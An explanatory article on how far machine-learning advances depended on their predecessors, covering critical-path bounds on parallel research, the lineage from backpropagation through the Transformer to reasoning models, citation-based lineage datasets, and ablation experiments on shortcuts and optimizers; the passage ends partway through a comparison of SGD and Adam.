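# Dependency chains in machine learning progress: how much each advance needed its predecessors

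## What it means for one advance to need another

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A layer is one stage of that function. It takes in a list of numbers, transforms them and passes the result to the next layer. Training means adjusting the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on each weight, and the optimizer is the rule that uses this information to change the weights.

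In the 1980s, several groups found that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer of learned features. A large image-recognition network won a major contest in 2012, researchers added attention to machine translation in 2014, and the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, followed in 2017. Each advance borrowed from earlier work, but it is much less clear that each had to wait for that work. If each did, a field with twice as many people in 1990 would have reached the Transformer hardly any sooner. If most of the advances did not depend on one another, people could have worked on them at the same time, and the whole sequence could have taken much less time.

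Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, discuss this in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet broken the problem into sub-problems such as isotope separation and explosive lenses. Once physicists had done so, more money could speed up the work. This is a counterfactual judgement, and it does not quantify how much a given number of extra people would speed up the work.

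### Total work and the longest chain

A dependency graph is a diagram of research results in which an arrow runs from each result to those that needed it. Its critical path is the longest chain of results that people must obtain one after another. Computer scientists draw the same diagram for programs, with instructions in place of results. *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025) defines two quantities for it. The total work, W, is the time one worker would need to do everything. The length of the critical path, S, is the time an unlimited number of workers would need.

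A team of p people needs at least W/p to finish, which is the time it would take if they divided the work perfectly. They also need at least S, because the steps in the longest chain must be done in order. The team can therefore never be more than W/S times as fast as a single worker, however large p becomes.

There is also a ceiling, provided that nobody sits idle while a result is ready for work. Let every result take one month, and sort the months into full ones, in which all p people are busy, and slack ones, in which fewer than p results are ready. In a slack month people work on everything that is ready, including the next link of every longest remaining chain, so what remains of the critical path gets one month shorter. That can happen at most S times. If there are x slack months, they yield at least x results and leave at most W − x for the full months, which yield p results each.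 The total is at most x + (W − x)/p. This grows with x, and x cannot exceed S, so the time is at most

S + (W − S)/p.

Westrick gives a slightly looser form, S + W/p. walkccc's *27.1 The basics of dynamic multithreading*, a set of worked textbook solutions, proves the tighter one. Stony Brook University's *CSE613 lecture 5* credits the theorem to Graham in 1968 and Brent in 1974.

If twelve results take one month each and the longest chain of dependent results has four, then the total work W is 12 months and the longest chain S takes 4 months. No team, however large, can finish more than three times as fast as one person.

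| People | At least (months) | At most (months) | At most, if a one-month result cannot be split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 |

The gap between floor and ceiling comes from the order in which people do the work. Suppose three people have to produce the twelve results, four of which form a chain while the other eight are unconnected. If one person starts on the chain at once, everything is done in four months. If all three begin with the unconnected results, the chain starts only in the third month and the work takes six months, even though nobody is idle while a result is ready to be worked on. Two people could finish in the same six months if one of them started on the chain at once.

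Real research falls short of this ceiling, which assumes that everyone can see which results are ready and that no two people work on the same one. In 1932 the physicists could not have drawn the graph. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams who write the same paper produce little more than one team would, because anyone can reuse an idea once it exists.

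*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the W/S limit, under the name Amdahl's law, to science as a whole. It assumes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI agents can take over and run in parallel, and that the other 10% is a serial chain of insights that adding agents cannot shorten. The limit is then a tenfold speed-up. A century of biology would take ten years, the slow end of the five to ten years estimated by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But the 10% and the single chain are both assumptions, and the limit depends on the shape of the dependency graph and on what its arrows stand for. If the same insights fell into two unconnected chains of equal length, S would halve and the limit would rise to twentyfold.

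### Component, idea and resource dependencies

In a component dependency, the later method does not work, or works much worse, without the earlier one. Very deep image networks depended on shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with and without shortcuts. Going from 18 to 34 layers increased the error from 27.94% to 28.54% without shortcuts, but reduced it from 27.88% to 25.03% with them. The shortcuts added no weights, so the improvement did not come from making the networks larger.

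At 18 layers, the shortcuts made almost no difference to the final error. Image networks therefore needed shortcuts only beyond a certain depth. A component dependency can be strong or weak, and its strength depends on scale, so some researchers prefer to measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Training compute is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

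In an idea dependency, which is looser, people would probably not have thought of the later method without the earlier one, though the later method may run without it. Attention is the clearest case. The translation systems of 2014 used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a summary forward. The leading kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates, values between 0 and 1, control what enters, stays in and leaves a memory cell. These systems compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) fixed this with attention. For each word of the translation, the network computes a weight for every position in the source sentence and uses these weights to sum the vectors it has stored for those positions.

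Attention began as an addition to a recurrent network. Three years later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent network and introduced the Transformer, which relates the words of a sentence to one another using attention alone. The Transformer therefore has no component dependency on recurrent networks, though an idea dependency is defensible. Evidence for an idea dependency is weaker than evidence for a component dependency because it can't come from an experiment. Researchers can remove the shortcuts from a 34-layer network and measure the effect, but they can't rerun the 2010s without recurrent translators to see whether attention would still have been invented.

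A resource dependency exists when the later method needed compute, data or software that did not exist before. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. According to a prologue in the paper's 2017 reprint, many researchers in the 1980s had concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too hard, but those networks had needed far more labelled data and computation. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled images, where earlier collections had held tens of thousands, and took five to six days on two graphics processors.

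Extra machine-learning researchers could have done little to make those processors arrive sooner, but extra people could have sped up the data. The ImageNet pictures were labelled by hand through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and more people could have labelled them faster once there was a web to collect pictures from. Better methods can also make up for limited hardware. AlexNet used a simpler activation function, the rule that converts a unit's input into its output, and networks with it trained several times faster than similar networks with the traditional function. AlexNet's creators thought they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. The date at which a resource becomes sufficient for an advance therefore usually depends on how well researchers can use it.

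### Alternative predecessors

The bounds on time assume that a result needs all of its predecessors, so work on it begins only when the last of them is available. Often, either of two predecessors would have been enough. Work can then begin when the first of the two is available, which may shorten the chain.

Suppose A leads to B, B to C and C to D, and each takes one month, so D arrives after four months. If D works equally well on top of E, a one-month result that needs nothing before it, D can arrive after two months, and A, B and C are no longer on the critical path. In general, a result's finishing time is its own duration plus the *latest* finishing time among its predecessors if it needs all of them, or the *earliest* if any one is enough.

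Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer on attention, which doesn't by itself account for word order, so they added a signal for each word's position, made from sine and cosine waves. They also tried position signals that the network learned during training, and the results were nearly identical. The Transformer therefore needed some position signal, but it didn't need either of these two in particular.

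The shortcuts are a larger case. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, introduced highway networks, in which a gate at each layer sets how much of the input the layer transforms and how much it carries forward unchanged. They say they took the gates from the LSTM, though a highway network contains no LSTM. He and colleagues describe highway networks as concurrent with their own residual networks, which counts against a chain running from the LSTM through highway networks to residual networks. Their shortcuts have no gates, and they list other precedents, including an early practice of adding a linear layer from a network's input directly to its output. Researchers have some interest in presenting their work as independent, so this account is not conclusive. If it is roughly right, the LSTM's gates led to one of several routes to very deep networks.

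A historical chain gives only an upper limit on the length of the necessary one, because a shorter sequence of discoveries may have sufficed too. Even that limit holds only if the record is complete. Papers cite the influences their authors remember and think worth citing, so the recorded chain may leave out a software library, or a trick that everyone in the laboratory knew, and be too short.

### Search time and experiment time

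The four-month minimum in the example also assumes that nobody can finish a month's work sooner. Part of the time behind a result is search time, spent thinking of things to try, writing the code and discarding what fails. Several people can share that work. The rest is experiment time, spent waiting for a training run to finish. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger Transformer for 300,000 steps of one second each, about three and a half days on eight processors, and each step started from the weights the previous step produced. With enough chips, more people could have done other runs during those days, but they could not have made this run finish sooner.

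If each four-week result in the example takes three weeks of search and one week of experiment, the chain of four takes sixteen weeks. Ten people who divide the search perfectly could shorten it to 5.2 weeks, but no number of people could shorten it below four weeks, because each of the four experiments still takes a week.

Assuming that search can be divided perfectly among parallel attempts is optimistic. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compares two ways of using language models to search for solutions to a problem: many independent attempts in parallel, and a sequence in which later attempts build on earlier ones. Both started from the same initial solutions. Some form of sequential search generally did better, though the best form varied with the task and the model, and sequential search produced less varied candidates. If human search is at all similar, part of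 the search time is also sequential.

The time experiments take can shrink. Trammell calls this time the "serial depth" of experiments and holds that only better technology, such as faster chips, can reduce it. Research sometimes produces that technology. A recurrent layer has to process a sentence one position at a time, while an attention layer processes all positions in a constant number of sequential operations. The smaller Transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence, trained in twelve hours. Such an advance shortens the experiments behind every later result that uses it.

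Researchers inside AI companies seem to expect the wait for experiments to matter a great deal. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five of them about a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each employee. They thought that even with 900 times the cognitive labour, limited computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back. This is only the informed opinion of five people, and a shortage of chips differs from a run that cannot go faster, because more chips would relieve the shortage.

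*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates technological progress with a fixed parallelization exponent, the power to which growth models of research raise the number of simultaneous researchers. But it also describes how a growing population of AI researchers might take the most easily divided tasks first. Each additional researcher would then help less, until newcomers had almost nothing useful to do and progress had to wait for experiments that can only run one after another.

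## The lineage from backpropagation to reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before answering. Three lines of research led to them: training networks with many layers, processing sequences such as sentences, and developing language models. The first two ran in parallel for about thirty years before meeting in the Transformer, and the third continues from there. Here, one method counts as a predecessor of another if the people who made the later one used the earlier one, modified it or credited it as a model for their own, whether or not they needed it.

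### Training networks with many layers

The perceptron of the late 1950s had one layer of adjustable weights. Its learning rule compared a unit's output with the right answer, so it could not train units in the middle of a network, where the right answers are unknown. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams took up this problem in 1986, in the best-known account of backpropagation. Their method works backwards from the loss. An early weight's effect on the loss is a product of the effects of each layer on the next, so a single backward pass can calculate the effect of every weight.

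That product also caused the main difficulty in this line of work, the vanishing gradient problem. The usual activation function at the time was an S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of 0.25. If each layer contributes a factor of 0.25, the signal shrinks to about a millionth of its size over ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn.

Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation in 1989 to train a network that read handwritten postcodes. Their convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole picture, so a stroke detector learned in one place works everywhere and the network has far fewer weights to learn. Kunihiko Fukushima had arranged feature detectors in a similar way in 1980 but trained them by a different rule.

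In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way to train deeper networks one layer at a time, without labels. Each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a 1980s model that learns to reproduce the patterns in its input. The output of each layer became the input of the next. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov showed in the same year that backpropagation could then adjust the whole stack, because training no longer had to start from random weights.

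AlexNet's creators left this pretraining out in 2012, although they expected it would help. They combined the convolutional network with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and with the rectifier, an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 wherever a unit is active, so the product shrinks much less. They credited the rectifier to Vinod Nair and Hinton, who had tried it two years earlier in restricted Boltzmann machines, so an important part of AlexNet still came out of research on pretraining.

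By 2015 networks had tens of layers. Kaiming He and colleagues credit this to better-chosen starting weights and to normalization layers, especially batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy published that February. Batch normalization takes one unit's values over a small batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Two learned numbers then scale and shift the result. Researchers had long normalized a network's inputs, and Ioffe and Szegedy extended the practice to the layers inside it.

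Beyond a certain depth, adding layers raised the error even on the training pictures. A deeper network could in principle match a shallower one by copying it and having the extra layers pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution. He and colleagues checked the gradients in their deep networks without shortcuts and found that they had not vanished. Batch normalization had therefore solved that problem, but the networks were still hard to train.

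Two answers came within seven months of each other. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, gave a first report of theirs in May. For an input x, a highway layer computes

y = T · H(x) + (1 − T) · x,

where H is an ordinary layer and T is the gate. Like the gates themselves, the trick of starting training with T close to 0, so that each layer mostly hands its input on, came from the LSTM. In the full paper that followed in July, Srivastava and colleagues trained networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits, with about 5,000 weights per layer whether or not the network had gates. The networks without gates became much worse with depth. At 100 layers, the highway network did more than a hundred times better than its plain counterpart.

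In December, He and colleagues published a version without gates:

y = F(x) + x.

A residual network uses shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, so the block's layers only have to learn how the output should differ from the input. If a layer isn't needed, training can move its weights towards zero. Residual networks with up to 152 layers won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Kaiming He and colleagues based their design on VGG, a 2014 network of up to 19 layers that extended AlexNet's approach, and they adopted batch normalization and a new method for setting the starting weights. The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) treats shortcuts as a trend shared by residual networks, highway networks and Google's Inception networks, which is a looser relation than one design descending from another.

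### Sequence models

A recurrent network applies the same layer once per word, so a sentence of fifty words gives backpropagation fifty layers to work through. Vanishing gradients were therefore a problem for recurrent networks long before anyone built image networks that deep. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to avoid them. It changes its memory cell by addition:

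new memory = old memory + gate × new information.

The old content is multiplied by exactly 1, so the product no longer shrinks along this path. A forget gate was added in 2000.

The residual layer of 2015 has the same form without the gate. "Highway Networks" credits the LSTM for this form, but "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" does not, and the similarity alone does not show that the residual layer was derived from the LSTM.

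In 2014 two groups used pairs of recurrent networks for translation, with one network reading the source sentence and the other writing the translation. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues published their version in June, using a gated unit they described as a simpler relative of the LSTM. Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le followed in September with LSTMs and gave the approach its usual name, sequence-to-sequence learning. Attention also appeared that September, as a fix for this design.

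According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), most work over the next few years modified attention or applied it to new tasks. One modification was self-attention, in which the words of a sentence attend to one another instead of to a sentence in another language. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata built it into an LSTM in January 2016. In June, Ankur Parikh and three colleagues used attention without a recurrent network to compare pairs of sentences. Their paper is linked to the later one by Vaswani and colleagues partly through Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on both. According to a footnote in the later paper, he proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea.

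In the Transformer, each position in a sentence produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with every key by a dot product, meaning that it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is

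Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key. The division is there because a dot product adds up d terms. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has variance d. Large scores push nearly all the weight onto one position, where the gradient is tiny. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64, so they divided by 8, and they ran eight such attention operations side by side in each layer.

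Much of the rest of the Transformer came from research outside translation. Each part of a layer computes LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where the addition is the residual shortcut from image recognition. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton developed layer normalization as a variant of batch normalization. It takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units of a layer for one example, instead of over many examples for one unit, so it does not depend on the batch. Vaswani and colleagues trained the model with dropout and the optimizer Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Ba had introduced in 2014. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses both to set a separate step size for every weight. Kingma and Ba credited two earlier optimizers, AdaGrad and RMSProp.

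The Transformer appeared on 12 June 2017, not quite eleven months after the most recent of its main parts, layer normalization, which appeared on 21 July 2016. Residual shortcuts had preceded the Transformer by about eighteen months and attention by about thirty-three. Vaswani and colleagues added one small ingredient, dividing by √d, because dot-product attention had been found to do worse than an alternative when the vectors were long. For this finding they cite a comparison that Denny Britz and colleagues had published only three months earlier, in March 2017.

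The eleven months between layer normalization and the Transformer do not by themselves show that the Transformer depended on layer normalization. When a field publishes this quickly, almost any paper uses something less than a year old. The short gap is evidence of dependence only if no older technique would have worked instead, and establishing that takes an experiment. The team also wrote one code base, replaced it with another and evaluated what its members call "countless model variants", so a good part of the interval was search time.

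### Language models

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published GPT in June 2018. They trained the half of the Transformer that produces text to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then trained it further on labelled examples of particular tasks. They cited earlier work that had done the same with LSTMs, by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le in 2015 and by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder in 2018. Like the 2006 method, GPT learned from unlabelled data first and used labels later.

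In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how the loss of language models depends on their size. With enough data, the loss was roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, so doubling the size cut the loss by about 5%. They found similar laws for data and compute. OpenAI used these results to plan GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights published in May 2020. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

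The advice on dividing compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making models about 5.5 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in work known as Chinchilla, that size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. The earlier work that influenced GPT-3's design was therefore partly wrong.

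In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put worked examples with written-out intermediate steps into the prompt, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. This built directly on GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They also cited earlier work that had trained models to write explanations. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

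Learning from human feedback began outside language modelling. Paul Christiano and colleagues published it on 12 June 2017, the same day as the Transformer, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A network learned to give each clip a score, r, such that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

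The score then served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to obtain more reward. OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019 and to GPT-3 in 2022.

Reasoning models use reinforcement learning too, but a program can check the answers: it compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs the code that the model wrote. OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024 and published little about how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a method in January 2025 with its model R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores each one. The advantage of answer i is

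(score of i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. What the model writes before its answer is a chain of thought. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with automatic checks only and added rewards based on human preferences at the end of R1's training. Human feedback is therefore part of R1's history, but R1-Zero ran without it.

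*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also describes a small chain of another kind, in which later designs depended on an earlier one because they repaired a fault it had introduced. The original Transformer needed a lot of memory for long texts. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduced the memory but made the model worse. Grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention then recovered most of the loss. The post carries a caveat that it was written quickly by a non-expert, but this sequence is not controversial.

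### A dated table and a count

The table below lists twenty of these advances. The choice of entries, the arrows and the count that follows are this reference's own illustration, not a measurement of the field.

| Date | Advance | Predecessors in the table | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Backpropagation | none | perceptron |
| 1989 | Convolutional network | backpropagation | local feature detectors |
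| 1997 | LSTM | backpropagation | recurrent networks |
| 2006 | Layer-wise pretraining | backpropagation | restricted Boltzmann machines |
| 2012 | AlexNet | convolutional network | rectifier, dropout, ImageNet |
| Jun–Sep 2014 | Sequence-to-sequence learning | LSTM | earlier neural translation |
| Sep 2014 | Attention | sequence-to-sequence learning | two-directional recurrent networks |
| Dec 2014 | Adam | none | AdaGrad, RMSProp |
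| Feb 2015 | Batch normalization | backpropagation | normalized inputs |
| May 2015 | Highway networks | LSTM | starting weights |
| Dec 2015 | Residual networks | AlexNet, batch normalization | VGG, starting weights |
| Jan–Jun 2016 | Self-attention | attention, LSTM | none |
| Jul 2016 | Layer normalization | batch normalization | none |
| Jun 2017 | Learning from human feedback | convolutional network | reinforcement learning on games |
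| Jun 2017 | Transformer | attention, self-attention, residual networks, layer normalization, Adam | dropout |
| Jun 2018 | GPT | Transformer | language-model pretraining with LSTMs |
| Jan 2020 | Scaling laws | GPT | earlier measurements of loss against data |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | GPT, scaling laws | larger text collections |
| Jan 2022 | Chain of thought | GPT-3 | models trained to write explanations |
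| Jan 2025 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (R1) | chain of thought, human feedback | o1, newer reinforcement-learning algorithms |

The longest chain contains eleven of the twenty advances: backpropagation, the LSTM, sequence-to-sequence learning, attention, self-attention, the Transformer, GPT, scaling laws, GPT-3, chain of thought and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. If every advance took equally long, an unlimited number of teams could have worked through the table only about 1.8 times (20/11) as fast as a single team.

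Removing a single arrow does not shorten the chain much. If attention and self-attention had followed directly from backpropagation, without recurrent networks, the longest route to the Transformer would run through convolutional networks, AlexNet and residual networks, and the whole chain would still have ten links. It would also have ten if GPT-3 had not needed the scaling laws. Adding an entry can matter as much as removing an arrow. If VGG were added between AlexNet and residual networks, the route through image recognition would be as long as the one through translation, and removing recurrent networks would not shorten the chain.

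The selection of entries matters far more. Seventeen of the other nineteen entries are ancestors of the last one, and the exceptions are layer-wise pretraining and highway networks. Anyone who picks a famous result and lists its famous ancestors will get something close to a chain. The field also produced game-playing systems, image generators, speech recognizers and a vast number of failed attempts. These all add to the total work, but few of them would lengthen the longest chain. The figure of 1.8 is therefore much too low as an estimate of how much extra people could speed up machine learning in general. It is a better guide to how much they could have sped up this one result, but it still leaves out the failed attempts behind each entry, many of which different people could have made at the same time.

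The dependencies between these advances don't fully explain their dates. The chain spans a little over thirty-eight years, from 1986 to January 2025, and its third link, sequence-to-sequence learning, came about twenty-eight years in. The LSTM was available for seventeen years before anyone built a successful translator from two of them. Attention then followed within months. If the dependencies alone had set the pace, the early gaps would have been as short as the later ones, so something else must have caused most of the delay, such as a shortage of computing power, data or people interested in the problem.

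### What citations leave out and what they exaggerate

Nearly all the arrows in the table are based on what researchers chose to credit. Researchers cite work they needed, but they also cite as a courtesy to people working on the same problem, to give context, or to point to a rival. Kaiming He and colleagues cite dropout to say that they did not use it. Srivastava and colleagues cite layer-wise training partly to say that direct training is more attractive. An automatic count of citations would record both as dependencies.

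One citation can also reflect two relationships between papers. Kaiming He and colleagues present highway networks as concurrent work, but they also cite the May 2015 highway networks paper as one of two sources for the observation that deeper networks train worse. By their account, they learned about the problem partly from that paper, or at least found it confirmed there, and reached their solution separately. A graph with a single arrow between the two papers cannot show both relationships.

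Other dependencies do not appear in a paper's citations. "Attention Is All You Need" does not cite backpropagation, although the Transformer could not have been trained without it, because by 2017 it was too familiar to need a reference. Software is also easy to miss. The paper's footnote on contributions credits an in-house library, tensor2tensor, with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". Unpublished knowledge within a company is even harder to trace. DeepSeek could cite o1 as proof that the approach worked, but could not cite OpenAI's method because OpenAI had not published it.

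Three datasets from 2026 try to improve on citation counts by having a language model read the papers. *Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest. Its model labelled each citation in 1,030,314 papers with one of seven relations, four of which (extends, improves, replaces and adapts) count as descent. For every citation that was more than background, the model also had to copy out supporting passages, and a program discarded the link if the words did not occur in the citing paper. The labelling model chose the right relation 70.4% of the time, and a stronger model used for checking did so 93.0% of the time.

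Errors like these compound along a chain. The longest chain in the table has ten arrows. If each arrow had a 70.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten would be right about 3% of the time. If each had a 93.0% chance, that would rise to about 48%. These estimates are somewhat too low, because confusing "extends" with "improves" would not break a chain.

Wu and colleagues compared their graph with the histories given in 30 survey articles. The graph contained 91.0% of the surveys' methods and had a path for 89.7% of the links between them, though possibly through other methods. Getting a single history out of the graph is harder. For ConvNeXt V2, a recent image network, the surveys trace a line from VGG through residual networks. One search of the graph recovered that line. Another search from ConvNeXt V2 arrived at residual networks by way of speech recognition, the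 LSTM and highway networks. He and colleagues described highway networks as "concurrent" with their own work, which is evidence against residual networks having descended from them.

The search that did best would be a poor tool for measuring a critical path. It ranks chains higher if they are longer or have steps of one to three years. It also excludes links in which a paper only uses an earlier method as a component, such as the Transformer's use of Adam. That makes sense for tracing how ideas develop, but a critical path has to include those dependencies.

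*LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower relation that is easier to verify. It linked one paper to a later one if the later paper used the earlier one's method as a baseline, meaning a method to compare its own with in experiments. From 121,048 conference papers published between 2018 and 2025, it obtained 164,948 links. On 150 papers annotated by hand, 92.21% of the extracted links were correct, and the system found 93.71% of the true ones. The extraction is good, but a baseline is usually something the new method is meant to replace, and researchers can often compare their work with a method without having needed it. Wu and colleagues also deliberately cut up the graph's largest pieces, which popular baselines had held together, so its 3,950 separate pieces are not evidence of many independent branches.

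*Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to asking whether advances needed their predecessors. It used GPT-5 to pick a handful of key predecessors for each of 3,819 papers that three leading conferences had singled out between 2023 and 2025, and instructed the model to consider whether each paper's core idea would exist without them. On 77 papers with known predecessors, GPT-5 found 89.73% of those predecessors, but this figure does not show how many of its other choices were wrong. The instructions also excluded foundational works that everyone cites, standard attention mechanisms, and general tools such as the programming library PyTorch, so the dataset has almost no record of the oldest and most widely shared dependencies. Liu and colleagues add that published papers show how researchers justify a result, which may differ from how they found it.

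They also tested whether language models could predict a paper from its predecessors. They gave models the predecessors of 77 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and asked for ten research ideas. In 49.35% of cases, another language model judged that at least one idea from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the real paper. This suggests that the next step is often fairly easy to guess given the right predecessors. But GPT-5 had chosen those predecessors using the finished paper. A researcher at the time would have had to pick the same few out of many thousands, and that may be most of the work.

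## Experiments that test whether a predecessor was needed

Only an experiment can test whether researchers needed an earlier advance, because citations just record what they used. An ablation removes one part of a system, or reverts it to an older version, and measures how much performance drops. A collapse in performance suggests a component dependency. A substitution experiment replaces the part with something else, and if the system still works about as well, the part was a replaceable step. Backdating applies later methods to an old network to find out how much those methods would have achieved without the advances in between.

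### Transformers without shortcuts

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) analyses a Transformer without the shortcuts around its layers. Attention computes weighted averages, which are more alike than the things they average, so a stack of attention layers alone drives every position towards the same vector and erases the differences between words.

The collapse speeds up as it goes. Attention weights depend on how the positions differ, so once the vectors are nearly equal, every position computes nearly the same weights and therefore nearly the same average. Let r measure how far the vectors are from being identical. Dong and colleagues proved that one layer reduces r to at most

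c · r³,

where c depends on the size of the network's weights. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.1, r is at most 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. Ordinary repeated averaging would shrink r only by a constant factor per layer. The proof guarantees collapse only if the weights and the starting differences are small enough, but in experiments it happened much more widely.

Shortcuts prevent this by letting information bypass layers. With one attention operation per layer, a 12-layer network without shortcuts has one route from input to output, which passes through all 12 layers. With shortcuts it has 4,096 routes, one of which skips every layer and delivers the input intact. The small feed-forward networks that follow each attention layer can slow the collapse, but layer normalization can't prevent it.

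Dong and colleagues then switched off the shortcuts in three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and all three models collapsed rapidly. But they did not retrain the models. The remaining weights had adapted to the shortcuts, so removing the shortcuts would have done damage even if a network could learn to work without them. The researchers expected retraining to slow the collapse.

Training without shortcuts from the start is a fairer test. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a standard Transformer without shortcuts got stuck at a training loss of about 7.5, roughly equivalent to guessing among 1,800 equally likely words. It learned once the researchers modified its attention. According to *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), the modified network needed about five times as many steps to match a network with shortcuts.

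The same paper cites experiments on image-recognition Transformers in which removing the shortcuts around attention was catastrophic, while removing those around the feed-forward layers did only modest harm. A feed-forward layer can reproduce its own shortcut if it is wide enough. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) notes that common activation functions satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so two units with opposite weights can together pass a number through unchanged. For vectors of length d, d extra units are generally enough. A somewhat wider layer can therefore represent everything the original layer and its shortcut could, so the shortcut's benefit there must be that it makes training easier.

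By 2026, shortcuts had become replaceable, at least in models of moderate size. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer language models without them, whereas an earlier method had worked poorly beyond 12 layers. They used starting weights that preserve vector lengths, an optimizer that adjusts whole matrices of weights together, and a depth-dependent correction to the attention scores. The models performed slightly worse than normal Transformers at full numerical precision but much better with numbers rounded to a few bits.

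Given the tools available when the Transformer appeared in 2017, shortcuts still look like a real component dependency. The evidence that they are replaceable came after another nine years of tool development. The family of optimizers that Ji and colleagues used, for example, includes Shampoo, from 2018, and several later methods.

### Transformers without Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is much older than Adam. It changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, estimated from a batch of examples, and uses the same step size for every weight. Researchers usually add momentum, so each step follows a running average of recent gradients. Researchers used SGD to train most of the successful image networks of the 2010s, but some had reported that it could not train Transformer language models at all.

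Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for settings in which it could. They trained a model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tuned the step size and momentum for both optimizers. The table gives the perplexity on text held out from training. Perplexity expresses the uncertainty of the model's predictions as a number of equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

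| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

SGD was 7% worse than Adam at the smallest batch size and more than twice as bad at the largest. An ablation at 1,024 sequences per batch would have made Adam seem necessary.

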